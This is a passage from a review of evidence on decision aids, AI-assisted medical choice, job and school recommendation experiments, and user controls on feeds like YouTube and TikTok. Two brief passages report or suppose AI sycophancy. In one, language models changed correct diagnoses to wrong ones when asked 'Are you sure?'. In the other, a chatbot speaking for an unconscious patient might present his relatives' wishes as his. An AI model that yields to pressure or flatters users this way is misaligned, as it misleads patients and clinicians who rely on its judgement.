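Treatment concordance is the share of patients who receive the treatment they said they preferred. Nine patients with the full aid did not receive their preferred treatment, compared with 24 in the control group. All the differences in the table were statistically significant except the one in surgery rates. The trial was too small to establish that those rates were similar, although Jayakumar and colleagues describe them that way. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval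 for the difference, from 1 percentage point lower with the aid to 21 points higher.

### Similar totals and better matches

If the surgery rates really were similar, higher concordance would be the result we should expect from an aid that preserves choice. Suppose that 20 patients in 100 want a knee replacement. Without an aid, surgeons operate on 20 people, but only ten of them wanted it. Another ten wanted the operation and didn't get it, so concordance is 80%. With a good aid, surgeons still operate on 20 people, but 18 of them wanted it, and concordance rises to 96%. The total stays the same because eight more people get an operation they wanted and eight fewer get one they didn't.

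Concordance alone could not establish this. An aid biased towards surgery might lead another 15 patients to want the operation. If all 35 then had it, concordance would be perfect, because it compares the treatment with what patients say they want after using the aid. The warning sign would be the rise from 20 operations to 35. An unchanged total is not enough either, since the total would also stay the same if everyone ignored the aid.

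The total number of operations can also change for good reasons. If patients refuse surgery because they misunderstand it, a good aid should lead to more operations. Researchers can check for this by asking patients what they want and believe before they see the aid, then seeing whether those who changed their minds had corrected a mistake.

In the knee trial, 24 patients with the full aid wanted a replacement and 25 had one. In the control group, 19 wanted one and 15 had one. Patients with the full aid were also more confident of their preference, so some of the improvement in concordance may come from patients becoming surer of what they wanted. That would still be a benefit, but it would not mean that hospitals were following patients' wishes more closely.

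### How far to trust the knee trial

The trial took place at one clinic, where physiotherapy, weight management and other alternatives to surgery were available in the same building. Patients at a hospital that mainly performs operations might have fewer options, whatever they learned from an aid. For this reason, Jayakumar and colleagues call for trials elsewhere.

Nobody was blinded, so the surgeons knew which patients had the full aid. There were only two surgeons, and one of them, Kevin Bozic, had helped to develop the aid. He and Jayakumar report no personal financial interest in it, although their university has a royalty agreement with the company behind it. The surgeons could have unintentionally talked more carefully with patients who had used the full aid. This matters particularly for the decision quality score, which depends on patients' reports of whether they were offered a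 choice, discussed the pros and cons, and were asked what they wanted. Jayakumar and colleagues left out the part of the questionnaire that tests knowledge. The groups scored almost the same on a second questionnaire, which covered how well clinicians had explained and listened.

The improvement in knee health is hard to explain. The groups differed by only three points after three months, but by more than 22 after six to nine months. Surgery can't account for the larger gap, because with ten more operations per 100 patients, each operation would have to add over 200 points on a scale that stops at 100. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that the aid made patients more engaged, gave them better expectations and helped them keep to their treatment. They may be right, but Cheng and colleagues found no effect of decision aids on patients' health in the trials they pooled. Another team should replicate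 the result before anyone relies on it.

The trial also tested predictions and preference questions together. The preference questions may have produced most of the effect, in which case a paper form could replace the AI. Earlier evidence on personal predictions for knee surgery is mixed. Jayakumar and colleagues describe two trials by Bansback and colleagues. In the first, an aid with individual estimates improved decisions, mainly by increasing knowledge. The second found no clear advantage over usual care in regret, satisfaction or quality of life. A trial with four groups (education alone, education with preference questions, education with predictions, and all three) would separate the effects.

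Finally, the three scales all run from surgery to no surgery, so they leave out much of what patients care about. Dave X's answer to the question about time off would have reflected his difficulty with leaving his wife alone, but it would have counted against surgery even though he wanted surgery later. Similarly, the model gives patients personal odds for surgery but not for exercise or injections, because its developers trained it only on people who had the operation. Jayakumar and colleagues hope to add predictions for the other treatments.

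### What patients and clinicians want from AI

Recent reviews don't support a general claim that AI improves shared decision making, in which patients and clinicians choose a treatment together. Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026), in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, examined 21 sources, including three earlier reviews, and found that only a minority directly measured the quality of the decision process. Many measured accuracy, ease of use or workload instead. One of the earlier reviews covered 39 publications on planning care with AI, which differed too much to yield an overall estimate.

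Another of those reviews covered 26 studies of people's views on decision aids that use AI. Patients often found them clear and useful. Clinicians worried about outdated information, missing risk factors, bias, and patients getting too much or too little treatment. Di Palma and colleagues also describe interviews with 18 patients, eight health professionals and eight developers about software that predicts depression after childbirth. The interviewees wanted information they could act on, a professional to interpret it, and clarity about who was responsible for errors and follow-up.

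Clinicians often worry about the time decision aids take. Morse, Reale and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician Needs and Requirements for a Decision Aid Navigator*, interviewed 13 clinicians about software that finds a suitable decision aid for each patient. All wanted it built into the electronic health record, and one said that vendors always promise seamless integration but "It never is". In the Cochrane review, aids that patients used before an appointment did not clearly change its length, and those used during it added about a minute and a half. These figures exclude the time clinicians spend learning to use each aid and keeping up with the evidence behind it.

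The clinicians also wanted somebody to vet the aids, and some would rely on a medical organisation or a committee in their health system to do so. This is reasonable, because a busy doctor can't check the research behind every aid. But it also gives the organisation or committee considerable influence over which options patients hear about, so it should publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting an aid.

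Di Palma and colleagues propose that clinicians tell patients when AI has influenced a recommendation, and how. A patient needs to know if a risk estimate changed the treatment her doctor suggested, but not if software corrected the spelling in her letter. They also want clinicians to check the output against independent evidence, and warn that asking the system to reconsider is no substitute. They cite a test of ten language models in which asking "Are you sure?" led the models to change more diagnoses from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Patients and clinicians should also be able to question the objective behind the advice, since a system set up from an insurer's point of view may favour a different treatment given the same medical facts.

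Their proposal on preferences is the most relevant to informed choice. They want clinicians to ask patients what matters to them, and not replace their answer with a prediction. Nobody has yet tested whether the framework improves care.

### When the patient cannot answer

Some patients cannot say what they want because they are unconscious or have advanced dementia. They may have recorded their wishes beforehand, which doctors call advance care planning, but the record may not cover the situation that arises. Relatives and doctors then have to work out what the patient would have chosen. Software could also predict this from the patient's records or from the choices of similar people.

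The argument for using the software is that somebody has to guess the patient's wishes anyway. A daughter may never have discussed ventilators with her father, and may find it hard to separate his wishes from her own hope that he will survive. The software's guess should therefore be compared with hers. A prediction could also relieve her of some of the burden, or give her a reason to reconsider if it differed from her own guess.

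The evidence for using AI to predict patients' values is still limited. Di Palma and colleagues describe a review of 67 studies on using AI to measure or predict these values. The technical results were promising, but few researchers had tested the systems in real care, and the data often did not represent all kinds of patients. Most of the systems also predicted preferences without helping patients understand or express them.

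Even if a program's high accuracy held up in practice, it could still fail patients with unusual wishes. Suppose 80 of 100 unconscious patients would want to go on a ventilator and 20 would refuse. A program that always answers yes is right 80% of the time, but wrong about every patient who would refuse. Relatives who are right about three-quarters of each group are only 75% accurate overall, but they correctly judge what 15 of the 20 refusers would want. Here too, researchers should report results separately for people with unusual wishes.

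A wrong prediction is also harder to correct than wrong advice, because the patient cannot object. The hospital cannot use treatment concordance to check the system afterwards either, because the patient never stated a preference to compare with the treatment. If relatives consult a chatbot that speaks for the patient, it could sycophantically present their wishes as his. And if Chang is right that people settle some hard choices by committing to an option, there may be no existing answer for the software to predict.

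These objections are much weaker if people use the software while they can still decide. A patient could answer its questions about situations she might face, see what it would predict, and correct it. Her corrections would give her relatives and doctors a record of what she said, including where she differs from people like her. Di Palma and colleagues accept this kind of use, in which AI prompts questions and helps to organise a patient's preferences. If she later loses the ability to decide, her doctors can give priority to her own answers and treat any prediction about a situation she never considered as a guess.

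## Field experiments in job search, school choice and media

A job or school place that goes to one applicant is lost to the rest, whereas one patient's knee replacement rarely prevents another patient from having one. Employment services, school systems and online platforms have let researchers randomly assign different kinds of support to real users, sometimes hundreds of thousands at once. These experiments show what people did when the outcome mattered to them, but seldom what each person wanted, so a wider search or a new job doesn't prove that someone made a more informed choice. The results from before 2025 come from systems much simpler than today's chatbots.

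### Suggestions that widened a job search

People who lose a job tend to look for the same kind of job again, even when few employers are hiring. Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019), in *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost*, tested software that suggests alternatives. They invited 300 job seekers in Edinburgh to search for real vacancies in a computer room once a week for 12 weeks. Everyone used a standard search page for the first three weeks, and then half were offered an optional page that suggested related occupations. When they entered the occupation they wanted, the page listed the occupations that people in that line of work most often move to, along with occupations that need similar skills. They could then search for vacancies in all of them with one more click.

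The suggestions widened people's searches by 0.2 standard deviations, about as much as searches widen over three months of unemployment. Job interviews rose by 44%, and roughly doubled among people who had been searching narrowly. Most of the extra interviews came from searching outside the computer room, so people seem to have used the suggestions there. There was no sign that more people found jobs, but the trial was too small to tell.

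*Do the Long-Term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2022; published in *The Economic Journal* in 2026) describes a later trial that also tracked whether participants found work. The 800 participants had been out of work for more than five years on average. When those with the new software searched by occupation, their searches covered nearly four times as many occupations. Their chance of finding a job that lasted at least six months rose by three to five percentage points. The evidence for this increase is fairly weak, because it was significant only at the 10% level and just loses significance if the analysis includes about 600 eligible people who never used the site.

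The participants who got suggestions also named fewer occupations themselves. They had more options overall, but a larger share came from the software. More of their stable jobs, as a proportion, were in a standard list of 18 occupations that require no qualifications. Such a job may be a real opportunity for someone who has been out of work for five years. But people may also have settled for the first occupation on the list, and employment figures can't distinguish between these possibilities.

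A newer and much larger trial, reported in *Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects* (Belot, de Koning and colleagues, 2025), covered 30,129 people in the Netherlands who were looking for work in 21 occupations with few vacancies. About two-thirds got a message that explained how poor their prospects were and suggested occupations with better ones, listing the job prospects and required skills for each. Almost 80% of recipients opened it. Among people with no paid work whose occupations had long-term problems, employment was 5.2% higher after 18 months than in the control group, and earnings were 6.4% higher.

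A survey before the trial had found that job seekers were willing to consider other occupations, but that their estimates of their chances of finding work in them were almost unrelated to their actual chances. The message, which people were free to ignore, therefore corrected a factual mistake. Dutch officials have also required people to search more broadly, but Belot and colleagues cite a study by van der Klaauw and Vethaak which found that this can reduce people's chances of finding work.

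### Help that narrowed a search or left it unchanged

The Edinburgh software instead narrowed the searches of people who were already searching broadly, with no clear change in interviews. Belot and colleagues suggest that these people took the list as evidence about the occupations it left out. A job seeker who is considering 15 occupations and sees ten suggestions may reasonably conclude that those not listed suit her less, and stop applying for them. Any short list of recommendations could have this effect, even if the user can still search for everything.

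Facts about the options a person is already considering can also narrow their search. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2022), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, randomly varied what 92,098 unemployed people in Denmark saw on the official website they had to visit every week. Some saw suggestions for other occupations, and sent slightly more of their applications to those occupations. Others saw the number of nearby vacancies in the occupations they had already listed, and concentrated more on those. A third group saw both, and the range of occupations they applied for did not clearly change.

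The narrowing in Denmark may well have been an improvement. People who saw the vacancy counts or suggestions applied for occupations with more vacancies per job seeker. If someone wants to stay a carpenter and learns that there are plenty of carpentry jobs, she has good reason to stop applying for other work. If we measured only the breadth of her search, this would look like a loss.

General coaching had little effect on the breadth of people's job search or on employment. *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment?* (Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Bob Emploi, a French website that gives personalised advice on how to look for work. In a trial of 212,277 people, encouraging some of them to use the site raised its use by 27 percentage points. Users felt more supported, but they did not consider a different range of occupations and were no more likely to be in work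 at any point over 18 months. The trial was large enough to rule out all but small effects. Ben Dhia and colleagues suggest that coaching may need to come with specific job recommendations.

Specific recommendations can still mislead people if they are based on the wrong facts. Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari (2025), in *Helping jobseekers with recommendations based on skill profiles or past experience*, compared two ways of choosing occupations to suggest to job seekers in Zurich. One looked for occupations similar to the person's last job. The other tested the person on 12 skills, such as memorisation and tolerance of stress, and gave the results half the weight in the ranking. Among about 1,250 participants, neither method clearly raised the share who found work. But the skill tests did help people whose last job had suited them badly and who had little experience in it to give up by changing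 occupation.

In both versions, the other half of the ranking came from the person's previous occupation, including its typical interests and work values. The software measured people's abilities but inferred what they cared about from that occupation, so someone who had left sales because she hated competing with colleagues would still get suggestions based on a typical salesperson's values.

### What a job recommendation should maximise

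Most commercial systems learn to predict what users will do, such as which vacancies they will click on or apply for. Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023), in *How can AI improve search and matching?*, tested one on Sweden's largest job board, with 1.9 million users. It recommended vacancies that people with similar clicks had viewed. Clicks on the recommended vacancies rose by 44%, but clicks overall rose by only 0.4%, because people clicked less on everything else. Employment rose by about 0.7%. Recommendations increased people's chances of getting the job more when the vacancies were less popular, or further from the person's home or usual occupation.

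Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, argue that predicting behaviour is the wrong aim. A vacancy's value to a job seeker depends on how much she would like the job and how likely she is to get it. Someone may apply for a job that she has almost no chance of getting, and an employer may be keen to hire her for a job she doesn't want. In their model, a vacancy's value is proportional to

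*p* × [−ln(1 − *a*)],

where *a* is the probability that she applies if she sees the vacancy, and *p* is the probability that she gets the job if she applies. The term in brackets converts the chance of applying into a measure of how much she stands to gain. It grows faster than *a* because a vacancy that she would almost certainly apply for must be far better than one she is unsure about. With invented figures for three vacancies:

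| Vacancy | Chance she applies | Chance an application succeeds | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum curator | 60% | 5% | 0.046 |
| Archive assistant | 20% | 30% | 0.067 |
| Night-shift packer | 2% | 50% | 0.010 |

The best recommendation is the archive job, but a system that predicts applications ranks the curator's job first, and one that predicts success ranks the packer's job first.

Bied and colleagues ran two experiments with the French public employment service. In the first, job seekers responded better to recommendations that combined their stated search criteria with their chances of being hired than to recommendations based on either alone. The second added a system that predicted applications and another that approximated the formula. Both new systems did much better than the original ones, particularly on clicks and applications. The approximation scored highest on the model's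 own measure of welfare, but only by a small margin. Predicting applications may therefore work fairly well in practice even if it is the wrong aim in theory.

The comparison may make both new systems look better than they are. Applications are the main evidence of what people want in the welfare measure, so a system that predicts applications well is likely to score well. The model also assumes that job seekers know their chances of success, although the Dutch survey found that many don't. The experiments compared designs and did not measure how much any of them would raise employment.

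### A warning that leaves the ranking to the family

Many cities assign school places with a central algorithm. Families list schools in order of preference, and the algorithm combines their lists with the schools' priorities. Some of these algorithms are strategy-proof, which means that no family can do better by misstating its preferences. Under these algorithms, it might seem unnecessary for families to know their chances of admission.

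Families need to know their chances of admission to decide how many schools to look for. Suppose a family lists three schools and believes it has a 60% chance at each, independently of the others. It would then expect a 0.4³, or about 6%, risk of ending up without a place. If its real chance at each school is only 25%, the risk is 0.75³, or about 42%. A fourth school matters only if the first three turn the child down, so it is more than six times as likely to matter as the family thinks. Because visiting schools takes time, a family that overestimates its chances stops looking too soon.

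Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice*, tested warnings to school applicants in Chile and in New Haven, Connecticut. The application platform estimated each applicant's chance of being left without a place and warned those at high risk. About 22% of those warned responded by adding schools, which cut their risk of not getting a place by 58%. They also ended up at schools that raise test scores by 0.10 standard deviations more.

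The warning gives the probability that the child will not get a place at any school on the current list. The family decides whether to look further, which schools to add and where to rank them. Under a strategy-proof algorithm, adding a school at the bottom of the list cannot reduce the child's chances at the schools above it. The system has to predict admissions, but it does not have to decide how much exam results, distance or step-free access should count, as it would if it named a "best match".

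Nearly four in five of the warned applicants added no schools to their lists. Some may have ignored the message or had no time to visit another school. Others may have preferred a private school, or another year at their current school, to any school they could add, and for them an unchanged list was an informed choice. The gain in test scores also needs careful interpretation because it uses the researchers' criterion, and a parent who chose a school for its music teaching might not count it as a gain.

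Families' false beliefs can change which school assignment rule is better for them. Under some rules, families can gain by giving up on a popular school to secure a less popular one, but only if they judge their chances correctly. In *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*, Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman (2020) estimated that families with their actual beliefs would do better under a strategy-proof rule. An analyst who assumed those beliefs were accurate would have concluded the opposite.

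Other information does push people towards particular goals. *Job information changes students' occupational interest in the Netherlands*, from the CDI, a British careers organisation, describes an experiment that gave 28,186 pupils in 243 Dutch schools facts about job opportunities and wages in the occupations that interested them. Their beliefs became more accurate, and their interests moved towards occupations with better prospects. The facts were true but covered only some of what matters in a career. A pupil who sees what nurses and accountants earn, but not how they feel about their work, may give salary more weight than she otherwise would.

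### A trial of AI career advice

*AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* (Baier, 2026) is testing whether people get better jobs when a chatbot asks what they want from work before recommending careers. The trial has randomly assigned about 4,000 young job seekers to a human mentor, an AI tool called Compass, both, or neither. Compass asks people about their preferences and skills, including skills from informal work, and recommends careers that suit them and are in demand locally. Half of the people who use Compass also have a further conversation in which the AI helps them plan and encourages them to act.

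Baier will measure employment and earnings after six to nine months, and will also score how well each person's main occupation matches the preferences they stated before getting any advice. The laboratory experiments on how to present options mostly lacked such a measure. An adviser that steered everyone towards well-paid office work would raise average earnings, but would score badly on this measure for people who had said they wanted to work outdoors or near their families.

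The further conversation also allows a test for persuasion. If it helps people act on advice that suits them, they should end up in better-matched jobs and stay in them. If it merely persuades them, they should follow the advice more at first, then regret it more and leave the job sooner. But good advice can also give people good reasons to change what they want, which makes the match harder to judge. Someone who discovers that she enjoys managing a shop will look badly matched if she said at the start that she didn't want responsibility. The trial runs until July 2027, and no results have been reported yet.

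### Variety for each person and variety for everyone

Recommendations for music, podcasts and products raise a different question, because there are enough for everyone. The usual worry is that software narrows what people consume. But a person's own consumption can become more varied while people become more like one another, and the reverse can happen too. Take four listeners who each play the same number of podcasts:

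| Pattern | What they play | Kinds per listener | Kinds across all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | One plays only history, one only cooking, one only sport and one only science | 1 | 4 |
| Shared | Everyone divides their time equally between news and comedy | 2 | 2 |

If recommendations move these listeners from the specialised pattern to the shared one, each listener hears twice as many kinds of podcast, but the group as a whole hears half as many. Moving them from the shared pattern to the specialised one has the opposite effect.

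Both changes follow from one equation. With variety measured in bits, and everyone playing the same amount,

variety across everyone = average variety within each person + differences between people.

For the specialised listeners this gives 2 = 0 + 2, and for the shared listeners 1 = 1 + 0. The last term is again mutual information, which here measures how much one can learn about the listener from the podcast. A recommender can therefore reduce the variety in what each person listens to and still increase variety overall, as long as it increases the differences between people by more.

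*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with about 900,000 Spotify users in 17 countries. Some users saw the podcasts most popular in their demographic group, while others saw recommendations based on the music they had played. The personalised recommendations led people to stream more podcasts. Each person's podcasts became less varied on average, while those of all users together became more varied. The recommendations also affected what people streamed elsewhere in the app.

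Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, ran an experiment with 1,138,238 customers of a large North American retailer that sold 82,290 products. "Customers who bought this also bought" recommendations made overall sales less diverse than no recommendations did. The effect was larger when the algorithm used purchases than when it used page views. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, an earlier theoretical paper, explains how this can happen. An algorithm that learns from past sales has little data on products that few people have bought, so it recommends popular ones and makes them more popular. Each shopper may discover new products, but these are often the same ones that other shoppers discover.

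The two experiments made different comparisons, so their results don't contradict each other. The Spotify experiment compared a personalised list with a list of popular podcasts, which already pushes people towards the same few. The retailer's experiment compared recommendations with none. The Spotify result therefore doesn't show that personalisation makes people's listening narrower than it would be without recommendations. Both experiments are older, and newer recommenders may behave differently.

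Variety in what people consume also doesn't measure how much choice they have. Somebody who loves history and finds five good history podcasts has gained, though her listening is now less varied. Somebody who gets only history because she once played an album of medieval music has lost, unless she can easily steer the recommendations or search for something else. The data could show the same drop in variety for both. Large differences between users could mean that a system serves their different goals, or only that it has sorted them into groups and shows each group something different. To find out, a researcher would have to ask some users what they had wanted to hear.

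### When places are scarce

Advice that widens one person's choices can narrow another's by sending too many people after the same jobs, which economists call congestion. Suppose a town has 100 waiters looking for work and ten care homes that each need one assistant, a job none of the waiters has considered. If software suggests care work to ten of them, all ten can get a job. If it suggests care work to all 100, each has one more occupation to consider, but 90 apply without getting a job and might have done better elsewhere.

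The Danish trial varied the share of job seekers in each area who got advice. The share was zero in ten municipalities, about 60% in 44 and about 90% in another 44. Because people also look for work in neighbouring municipalities, Altmann and colleagues calculated the share of advised job seekers across each municipality and those around it. Where fewer than half got advice, it raised recipients' working hours and earnings by 8.5% to 9.5% over a year. Where more than three-quarters got it, the gain disappeared. People who got no advice were not worse off for living among those who did, and may have gained slightly. Those who got advice crowded one another out, because the software gave similar people similar suggestions.

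The share of applications that went to recommended occupations rose only from 26.5% to about 27.1% in the first four weeks. It is hard to see how such a small shift could raise earnings by 9%, so the direction of the congestion effect is more convincing than the exact figures. A trial that compared only advised and unadvised people across the country would have shown small effects but not the reason for them.

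Congestion depends on where the advice sends people. The Dutch trial moved job seekers out of crowded occupations into ones that were short of workers, which also reduced competition for those who stayed. Belot and colleagues estimate that for every three extra jobs in their trial, other people lost one, and that about two-thirds of the benefit would remain if everyone in the crowded occupations received the advice. These figures come from an economic model fitted to the results because, unlike the Danish trial, the Dutch one did not vary the share of people advised. In Sweden, the software recommended individual vacancies, which differed from person to person, and congestion took away only a small part of the gain.

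A system can also account for competition among the job seekers it advises. In *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024) emailed recommendations for 40,000 French workplaces to about 500,000 job seekers, with another 300,000 as a control group. Their program estimated how many people each workplace would hire, how hard it would be for each person to change occupation, and how much applicants would reduce one another's chances of being hired. It then set the probability of recommending each workplace to each person to maximise total hiring, and drew the recommendations at random. People who received recommendations found about 1% more short-term jobs than the control group. The effect was small partly because the emails made people only about one percentage point more likely to apply to a recommended workplace.

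This program could give two people with the same skills and wishes different recommendations, and neither would necessarily see the workplace that suited them best. That is a defensible way to share out scarce opportunities, but a job seeker who assumes that her list contains her own best options will misunderstand it. The service should tell her that it also takes other applicants into account, and let her search the rest of the workplaces, as the French site does. Bied and colleagues' formula ignores competition between applicants, so a service that used it for everyone would need a further step to account for that competition.

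School places raise the same problem. If a warned family adds a school with empty seats, its child gains a place without taking another child's. If the school is full, the child can get in only by displacing another, who moves to the next school on their own list or ends up with none. So although risk fell by 58% for families that responded, the number of children without places might not fall by as much if every family responded. A platform could reduce the conflict by showing which schools usually have room, without ranking them for the family.

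When applicants all use AI to look better, they can also make it harder for one another to stand out. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved job seekers' cover letters, particularly those of weaker writers. The improvements did not lead to more interviews, because they were mostly in standard passages that recruiters give little weight. They also made the letters less informative overall. A careful letter is now weaker evidence that an applicant badly wants a particular job, because applicants who hardly care can send one too.

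## What control users have over recommendations

A podcast app that misjudges someone's taste does her little harm if she can easily change what it recommends. User control is any means of doing this, from a rating button to a written instruction. Large platforms now offer several kinds. Some change the system's goal, while others only correct its estimate of the user's taste.

### What each control changes

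Many feeds rank posts by a score that combines several predictions about the user. A simplified version has two:

score = *w* × (chance that you comment) + (1 − *w*) × (chance that you say it was worth your time).

Suppose a system estimates a 30% chance that you will comment on a political argument and a 20% chance that you will find it worthwhile. For a gardening post, the estimates are 5% and 60%. If the chance of a comment has a weight *w* of 0.9 and the chance of seeming worthwhile has the remaining 0.1, the argument ranks higher, with a score of 0.29 to the gardening post's 0.105. If *w* is 0.5, the gardening post ranks higher, with 0.325 to 0.25. The percentages are estimates of your taste, while *w* sets the goal the system uses to rank posts.

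Feedback buttons such as "Not interested" change the system's prediction of how you will respond. If pressing the button cuts the predicted chance that you'll comment on the argument to 5%, the gardening post ranks higher even with *w* at 0.9. But the system still favors comments, so it will promote the next post that seems likely to provoke you. To use the button well, you need to know that it exists and whether it affects one video, a whole channel or a whole topic.

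Topic settings let people name subjects they want more or less of, and some let them say how much. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) gave news readers an "Interest" slider that changed the number of articles on a topic. These settings don't change the recommender's goal, so a feed with less politics can still put the angriest political post first. They also require people to describe what they want as a topic, which is hard for someone who wants calmer posts about the same subjects.

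Sliders over objectives change *w* itself. For example, one might run from "posts I'll react to" to "posts I'll be glad I read". The user has to understand what each objective means and what she gives up by moving the slider.

Plain-language instructions are the easiest to write, but their effect depends on how the software translates them. The software could turn "fewer arguments" into a ban on politics, a list of blocked words or a lower *w*. Only lowering *w* changes the goal, and the user can't tell which of these she got unless the system shows her.

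Users who can choose among ranking algorithms can completely replace the goal their recommendations serve, for instance by picking one that puts the newest posts first. They need to know roughly what each algorithm favours, though they can also learn this by trying them. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) describes an experiment by Ekstrand and colleagues on the film site MovieLens, in which people tried several algorithms before settling on one.

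When users switch personalisation off, the system stops guessing about them as individuals, but they need to know what replaces those guesses. According to The Star's *Europe is cracking down on Big Tech* (2023), Meta's non-personalised feed for European users showed posts only from people they followed, newest first, while TikTok's showed videos that were popular nearby and around the world. Meta's feed also does not try to predict what will hold a user's attention, but TikTok's may still largely favour videos that do, since popular videos are the ones that hold most people's attention.

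### What a user could get by changing their ratings

Some recommenders won't recommend certain items to a user, however diligently the user rates. *Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) measures this limit. It defines an item as reachable for a user if some permitted change to the user's own ratings would make the system recommend it. A user's recourse is the share of unseen items they can reach. A system's availability is the share of items that at least one user can reach.

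Dean and colleagues studied matrix factorisation, a common method that describes each film and each user with a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, it multiplies each of the user's numbers by the film's matching number and adds up the results. In this invented example, the two numbers stand roughly for humour and suspense, and the user's taste is (*x*, *y*):

| Film | Humour | Suspense | Predicted rating |
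|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 1 | 0 | *x* |
| Thriller | 0 | 1 | *y* |
| Quiet drama | −1 | −1 | −*x* − *y* |
| Comic thriller | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2*x* + 0.2*y* |

A system that shows only the film with the highest predicted rating will never show the comic thriller to anyone. The comic thriller's predicted rating is always a weighted average of the other three films' ratings (0.4 times the comedy's, plus 0.4 times the thriller's, plus 0.2 times the drama's), so it can't be higher than all three. If we plot the films as points, the comic thriller lies inside the triangle that the others form, and the system can show only the films at the corners.

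Some users can't get the thriller recommended, even though it is available. Suppose a user has rated only one film, another comedy with the numbers 1 and 0. Changing that rating changes *x* but leaves *y* at zero. A high rating gets her the comedy and a low one gets her the drama, but she can't get the thriller until she can rate something suspenseful.

Dean and colleagues prove a more general result for ratings that can take any value. If a model uses 16 numbers per film, a user who can change the ratings of 16 sufficiently different films can reach every available film. So a more detailed model may make more films available, but users need to control more ratings to benefit.

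An experiment used MovieLens data with about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films. When the system represented each film with 16 numbers, only about 60% of films were available to people who had seen fewer than 100. With 256 or 512 numbers, about 99% were available, even when the system recommended very few films at a time. These are minimum figures because the quick test for availability can miss some available films. The unavailable films tended to have fewer and lower ratings. This disadvantage could reinforce itself, as it can for products with few sales.

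The advantage in recourse shifted from detailed models to simpler ones when users could only rate five new films and couldn't edit their history. Users could reach slightly more films if the five were random than if they were the ones the system expected them to like best.

Users who could reach a film may still not do so. In the example, a user who loved the comedy would have to give it a bad rating to see the drama. Dean and colleagues treat larger rating changes as harder for users to make, and warn that the analysis may give a false appearance of fairness if this measure of difficulty doesn't match how people behave. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, measure the highest probability of a recommendation that a user could achieve, instead of only whether the recommendation is possible. They argue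 that reachability doesn't inherently conflict with accuracy.

Unlike the human power metric, reachability counts items rather than goals, so five nearly identical thrillers count five times. It also takes the system's goal as given and measures only what users can achieve by changing its predictions.

### Whether the buttons work

Outside researchers rarely have access to a platform's model, but they can press its buttons and record what happens. Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, did this on YouTube for Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Their project had 22,722 volunteers and included a randomised experiment. They counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video that the user had already rejected. Mozilla gives the share of bad recommendations that each control prevented:

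| Control | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

YouTube replied that these tools apply to a particular video or channel and don't block a whole topic, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*. That may explain the low figures, but the buttons are still inadequate. One volunteer removed a video about how eating cookie dough every week affected a grandmother's bones, and for months kept getting similar videos about other people's injuries. Someone who rejects such a video probably wants fewer like it, and the label "Not interested" gives no sign that the button won't do this.

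*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports a much better result from the same button. Automated accounts watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly pressed "Not interested", which removed 88% of the topic's recommendations on average. The accounts had no other interests and never gave up, presumably unlike most of Mozilla's volunteers. Together, the studies suggest that a persistent user can remove most of a topic's recommendations from YouTube but that an occasional click does little. The paper also reports that 44% of the people surveyed didn't know the button existed.

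TikTok relies heavily on watch time to recommend videos, and it advises users to "simply use and enjoy the app". In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how much control users have over TikTok's main feed. They trained automated accounts to like a topic, then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts so they could compare different behaviour from the same starting point. In one test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not interested". In ten of 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the "Not interested" button worked significantly better than skipping. To reach the button, users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video.

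Kaplan and colleagues then had some accounts start watching the topic again. The topic came back in 11 of the 15 runs where accounts had skipped it, meaning that these accounts got significantly more of it than accounts that kept rejecting it. It came back in five of the runs where accounts had used the button. Its return suits someone who has taken up cooking again, but for someone trying to stop gambling, it means that a relapse can undo an explicit instruction. A button that only changes the system's estimate of a user's interests can't distinguish between these two people, because later viewing counts as newer evidence. The person trying to stop gambling needs a setting that stays in force until she changes it.

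Real users have mixed interests and are less persistent than these accounts, so Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that people will get the same results. Findings about TikTok also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and found significant changes. It also found signs that test accounts' explicit actions sometimes have no effect on recommendations.

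### New controls on four platforms

Platforms have recently begun to let people describe in words what they want to see. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced a tool called Your Algorithm for Reels, its short videos. By June 2026 it also covered the main feed and the Explore page. The tool shows users a summary of the topics Instagram has inferred they like and lets them type in topics they want more or less of. Labels such as "From Running" mark posts that result from these topics. Unlike a "Not interested" button, the tool lets users see and correct what the system has inferred. They still can't see or change what the ranking optimizes for within each topic.

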